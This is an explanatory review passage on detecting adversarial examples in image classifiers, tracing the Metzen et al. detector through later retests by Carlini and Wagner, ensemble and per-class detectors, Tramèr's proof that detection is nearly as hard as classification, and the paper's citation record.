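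Judging by a recent system, the restriction to one family of attack matters a good deal. Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained a separate verifying network against ℓ∞ attacks aimed at both it and the classifier. On CIFAR-10, this training cut the share of successful attacks that got past the verifier from 99.8% to 53.8%. With an ℓ2 attack, about 96% got past, though the limit on that attack also allowed a larger total change.

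### Why the dynamic detector is harder to fool

Inputs that fool both networks are a subset of those that fool the classifier, and Metzen and colleagues expected this subset to be small. A small subset is not enough to protect the static detector, since the dynamic adversary still found inputs that fooled both networks. They suggested two reasons why the dynamic detector did better. Training may have shrunk the subset further, or such inputs may remain but lie in more irregular places, where gradient-based attacks have trouble finding them.

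The detector protects against a better search only if it reduces the number of changes within ε that fool both networks. Suppose an attack succeeds on 25% of pictures. If no such change exists for the other 75%, a better search can't raise that rate. If such changes exist for 60% of all pictures, a better search could more than double the success rate against the same detector.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, gave this distinction a formula:

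$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta, f) = L(\theta) - \hat{L}(\theta, f)$$

Here θ is the network's weights and $f$ is a particular attack. $L$ is the average loss under the worst permitted change to each picture, and $\hat{L}$ is the average loss under the changes that $f$ finds. In the example above, where each successful attack counts as a loss of 1, the obscurity is 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35. Experiments measure $\hat{L}$, which can be lower than the true risk $L$ but never higher.

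The gap can be very large. Uesato and colleagues attacked several published defences with a gradient-free search, which repeatedly shifts all the pixel values up or down at random, measures the effect on the output, and averages the results to decide how to change the image. The accuracy of PixelDefend, a CIFAR-10 defence, fell from 75% to below 10%, while an adversarially trained classifier stayed at about 47%. Training against attacks can therefore improve robustness, but a good score against one attack is not enough to show that it has.

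Adversarial training can also fail as the second explanation describes. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed that a classifier trained against a single-step attack can reach a low training loss either by becoming robust or by making its loss curve so sharply around each picture that a single gradient calculation points the attack in a poor direction. They found the second outcome in an adversarially trained Inception v3 network. Examples made with the network's own gradients fooled it 26.6% of the time, while examples made on Inception v4, which was not used in the training, fooled it 36.3% of the time. The attacker with less access did better, contrary to the usual assumption that a defence that withstands an attacker with full access will also withstand weaker attackers.

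The Bosch detector is less exposed to this problem for two reasons. Its adversary recomputes the gradients at every step, so a single misleading gradient does less harm to the attack. The classifier is also frozen, so training the detector cannot distort the classifier's part of the update.

Training could still have made the signs of the detector's gradient a poor guide to what lowers $p_{adv}$. If so, the attack at σ = 0.3 would amount to a static attack with uneven steps of 0.25 and 0.1, which the detector could well recognise. The attack also always starts from the original picture. Tramèr and colleagues found that taking a small random step before calculating the gradient made a single-step attack much stronger.

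Metzen and colleagues reported no experiment that separates their two explanations. Random starting points, a gradient-free search, or examples made against a second dynamic detector could have exposed inputs that the original attack missed. Finding none would have been weaker evidence, because nobody can check every possible change. Even at ε = 1 with whole-number colour values, a CIFAR-10 image can have as many as $3^{3072}$ permitted versions.

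## Independent tests, a theoretical limit and the citation record

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner of the University of California, Berkeley, tested the Bosch detector within months of its publication. Their paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detection methods from seven papers. Metzen discussed his team's method with them, and they trained a ResNet with the same design and training procedure as the original classifier. It labelled 91.5% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 91.3% for the original.

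### The Carlini–Wagner retest

Carlini and Wagner considered an attacker who does not know a detector exists, one who has a complete copy of it, and one who knows how the defender trained it but has no copy. In every case the attacker had to produce a wrong label chosen in advance, which is harder than causing just any error.

The rebuilt detector caught 99% of simple attacks, but when an attacker unaware of it used the Carlini–Wagner attack, it flagged 81% of adversarial pictures and also 28% of ordinary ones. In the Bosch paper's own measure, those two rates give a detectability of 76.5%, which sounds tolerable. The false alarms make it much less so. The share of alarms that are real is

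$$P(\text{adversarial} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

where π is the share of inputs that are adversarial, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate. Suppose again that 1 input in 1,000 is adversarial. Out of 100,000 inputs, the detector flags 81 of the 100 adversarial ones and 27,972 of the 99,900 ordinary ones. About 0.3% of its alarms are real. Cutting the false positive rate to 1% while still catching 81% of attacks would raise that share to only 7.5%. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.08%.

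A better-trained detector might have scored higher. Carlini and Wagner found training the detector "very difficult and highly sensitive". They tried several optimisers, settings and starting weights, and reported the best detector they could get. Metzen and colleagues had similar trouble with training on ImageNet, where one of their detectors never did better than chance.

The attacker with a complete copy defeated the detector outright. With the detector in place, the mean ℓ2 distance between the original picture and its adversarial version rose 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, measured with colour values from 0 to 1. On the Bosch paper's scale of 0 to 255, these distances are about 43 and 58, within the range of 20 to 80 that Metzen and his team used for their own ℓ2 attacks. People still could not tell the altered pictures from the originals.

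Carlini and Wagner also tested whether keeping the detector secret would help. They split the training data in half, trained a detector on each half, and attacked one detector using only the other. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 84% of the adversarial examples also fooled the unseen detector. Allowing 28% more distortion raised this to 98%. They gave no such figure for CIFAR-10, although they noted that the Bosch team claimed robustness only on that dataset.

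As far as the published description shows, all these results concern a static detector. Carlini and Wagner wrote that they trained the Bosch detector the same way as another detector they surveyed, which learned from examples prepared in advance, and they never mention dynamic adversary training. The retest therefore confirmed, with a better attack, a weakness that Metzen and colleagues had already found in their own static detector.

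Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019) blur this distinction in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*. They describe the Bosch team's hardening procedure and then state that the detectors they have just discussed are much less effective against a strong attacker who adapts to them. They cite two works for this, but one of them, the Carlini–Wagner survey, does not support the claim for dynamic detectors.

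Carlini and Wagner ended with advice on evaluation and remarked that most of the papers they had examined followed none of it. They recommended that designers use the strongest known attacks, show that an attacker who knows the defence still fails, and publish their code. They also asked for both error rates instead of a single accuracy figure, including at least the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%. They warned against testing only on MNIST, because one method they examined worked there but not on CIFAR-10. It worked on MNIST largely because the border pixels of the digit images are nearly always exactly zero, and ordinary attacks change them.

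The Bosch paper meets these standards better than most papers of its time. Metzen and colleagues designed an attack on their own detector and used two sets of photographs, but the attack was not strong enough and they did not report separate error rates.

### Combined and hardened detectors

Combining several weak detectors might produce a stronger one. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested this on CIFAR-10 by combining the Bosch detector with a detector that takes the picture itself as input and a statistical test on the classifier's last hidden layer. The ensemble flagged a picture if any of the three did.

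An attacker who knew about all three detectors still evaded them. The ℓ2 distance needed rose from 0.11 to 0.18, but the changes remained invisible. He et al. suspected that the detectors shared weaknesses, so they made adversarial examples against each one separately and tested them on the other two. Examples built to fool the Bosch detector also fooled the picture-reading detector 51% of the time and the statistical test 92% of the time. Adding detectors to such an ensemble also adds their false alarms. He et al. do not mention dynamic training either.

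The closest later test of the hardening idea is by Yin and colleagues, who also trained detectors against an attack that adapts to them, but gave each class its own detector. The "cat" detector, for example, learns to accept ordinary pictures of cats and to reject pictures of other things that an attacker has altered to get the highest possible score from it. In one version of the system, an ordinary classifier chooses a label, and the detector for that label accepts or rejects the picture. Another version has no separate classifier. It uses the label of the highest-scoring detector and rejects the picture if that score is low.

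For CIFAR-10 they trained with an ℓ∞ limit of 8, eight times the limit in the Bosch team's dynamic experiment. They then tested two of the ten detectors against stronger attacks of up to 500 steps, compared with 40 in training. The probability that a detector scored a genuine picture above an attacked one barely changed, falling from 0.923 to 0.920 for one class and from 0.955 to 0.950 for the other.

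Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) wrote in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that Yin's team "seemed to have done everything right", and at first they expected the defence to hold. But they found a better attack on the complete system. At a false positive rate of 5%, their attack reduced the system's accuracy from 30% to 11% in the version with a separate classifier, and from 55% to 37% in the version without one. Both results are lower than the accuracy that adversarial training of an ordinary classifier achieves.

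However, the accuracy did not fall to zero, and longer attacks with ten random restarts removed only about one more percentage point. Tramèr and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone could push it much lower. So training a detector against an adapting attacker can give some protection, though less than the designers measured with their own attack. The dynamic detector's score of more than 70% also came from its designers' own attack, so a stronger attack would probably lower it too. It is unclear by how much, because the two systems differ in structure, in ε and in how their designers scored them.

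### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Researchers turned to detection partly because it seemed easier than classifying adversarial examples correctly. Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detection is nearly as hard, at least if computing time is unlimited.

The proof treats the classifier and its detector as one system that either labels a picture or rejects it. The system is robust at distance ε for a given picture if it labels the original correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within ε. Tramèr shows how to turn any such system into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at ε/2.

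Suppose an attacker has changed a picture $x$ into $\hat{x}$, at a distance of at most ε/2. The new classifier first runs the existing system on $\hat{x}$. If the system gives a label, that label is correct, because $\hat{x}$ is within ε of $x$. If the system rejects $\hat{x}$, the new classifier searches the pictures within ε/2 of $\hat{x}$ until it finds one, $x'$, that the system accepts, and outputs the system's label for $x'$.

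The search always succeeds, because the original picture is itself within ε/2 of $\hat{x}$ and the system accepts it. Whatever picture the search finds, its label is correct, because

$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

and the system never accepts a wrong label within ε of the original. With ε = 8, for instance, an attacker might move a colour value from 120 to 124. The search then covers values from 120 to 128, all of them within 8 of the original.

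Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but can correct only one. Conversely, a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector robust at ε, though the detector may reject ordinary images on which the classifier was not robust.

The search is impossible to run in practice, because for a CIFAR-10 picture and a search distance of 4 it might have to cover as many as $9^{3072}$ pictures. The construction is still useful for checking published claims, because it turns a claim about detection into one about classification, where researchers have a better idea of what is achievable. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors, and for 12 of them the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. One CIFAR-10 detector with a claimed robust accuracy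 of 75% at an ℓ2 distance of 2.9 implied a classifier with 75% at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. The detectors of Yin and colleagues were also among the 12.

An implausible implication does not prove a claim false, and Tramèr admits that nobody knows whether a very slow classifier could be more robust than any practical one. He doubts it because a lack of training data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, but accuracy falls on new ones. The factor of two also fits defences with mathematically proven robustness. The best such classifier he lists has a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at an ℓ∞ distance of 4, and the best such detector has 37% at a distance of 8.

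The Bosch detector is not among the 14, and Tramèr does not cite the paper. His method still makes it possible to check its strongest claim, the dynamic detector's accuracy of more than 70% at ε = 1. For detectors that report error rates, he uses the bound

$$\text{robust error} \le \text{FPR} + \text{FNR} + \text{classifier error}$$

where FNR is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector misses. If the 70% gives equal weight to both kinds of detector error, FPR and FNR add up to 60%. The classifier's own error on ordinary pictures is 8.7%. The total is 68.7%, which leaves a robust accuracy of at least 31%. Even if the 70% held against every possible attack, it would imply only a slow classifier with about 31% accuracy at ε = 0.5.

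That would not be surprising, because Tramèr lists a practical classifier with 85% accuracy at a distance of 2, four times the 0.5 implied here. At ε = 1, the detector would have needed an accuracy of about 97% before its claim implied anything better than that. The implication is even weaker for ordinary image files, because a limit of 0.5 is smaller than one step in a colour value and so permits no change. The reduction therefore gives no reason to believe or disbelieve the Bosch result. It would cast doubt on a claim that the same detector works equally well at a much larger ε, but Metzen and colleagues did not make that claim.

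### Citations and later use

Published citation counts for the paper disagree widely:

| Where the count appeared | Date | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Korean-language summary on the blog pod3275, which names no index | March 2019 | 196 |
| Emergent Mind, a site that summarises AI papers | July 2025 | 915 |
| ScienceGate, a literature database | April 2026 | 219 |

Indexes differ in which documents they search and whether they combine a preprint's citations with those of the conference version. The ScienceGate figure is almost certainly too low. It would mean the paper gained only 23 citations in the seven years after the blog post, and the same record lists no references, although the paper cites about twenty works. The count of 915 is more believable, though it also comes from a secondary site.

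Authors have cited the paper for different reasons. Krakovna welcomed it in May 2017 as encouraging news, and Lu and colleagues used it as a baseline for SafetyNet. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* presents it as an example of an "adversary detector network" and, unlike the Berkeley tests, describes the dynamic training. Yin and colleagues cited it as an early attempt to harden a detector.

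*Non-Intrusive Detection of Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks via Observer Networks* (2020) builds on the design by attaching a detector to every intermediate layer and combining their results. It describes the Bosch detector as the work most similar to its own method, and reports average accuracy across four attacks of 92.74% on one dataset and 90.53% on another. The ensemble result of He and colleagues is a reason for caution, because their three detectors also examined different things, yet an attacker who knew about them defeated all three at once.

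Tramèr and colleagues estimated that the share of new defences tested against attacks designed for them rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The Bosch team was early in running such a test. The attacks used in these tests were often too weak, however, and Tramèr's group got past all thirteen defences it examined, most of which had already been tested this way.

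In a recent detection paper, Vashagh and Razavi-Far designed attacks for their own system and reported ℓ∞ and ℓ2 results separately, which exposed a weakness that a single average would have hidden. The 2026 work on response profiles of vision-language models included AutoAttack among its tests, a much harder test than the fast method. But AutoAttack targets classifiers, and Tramèr and colleagues note that it cannot be applied directly to a defence that detects adversarial examples, so each new detector still needs an attack designed by hand.
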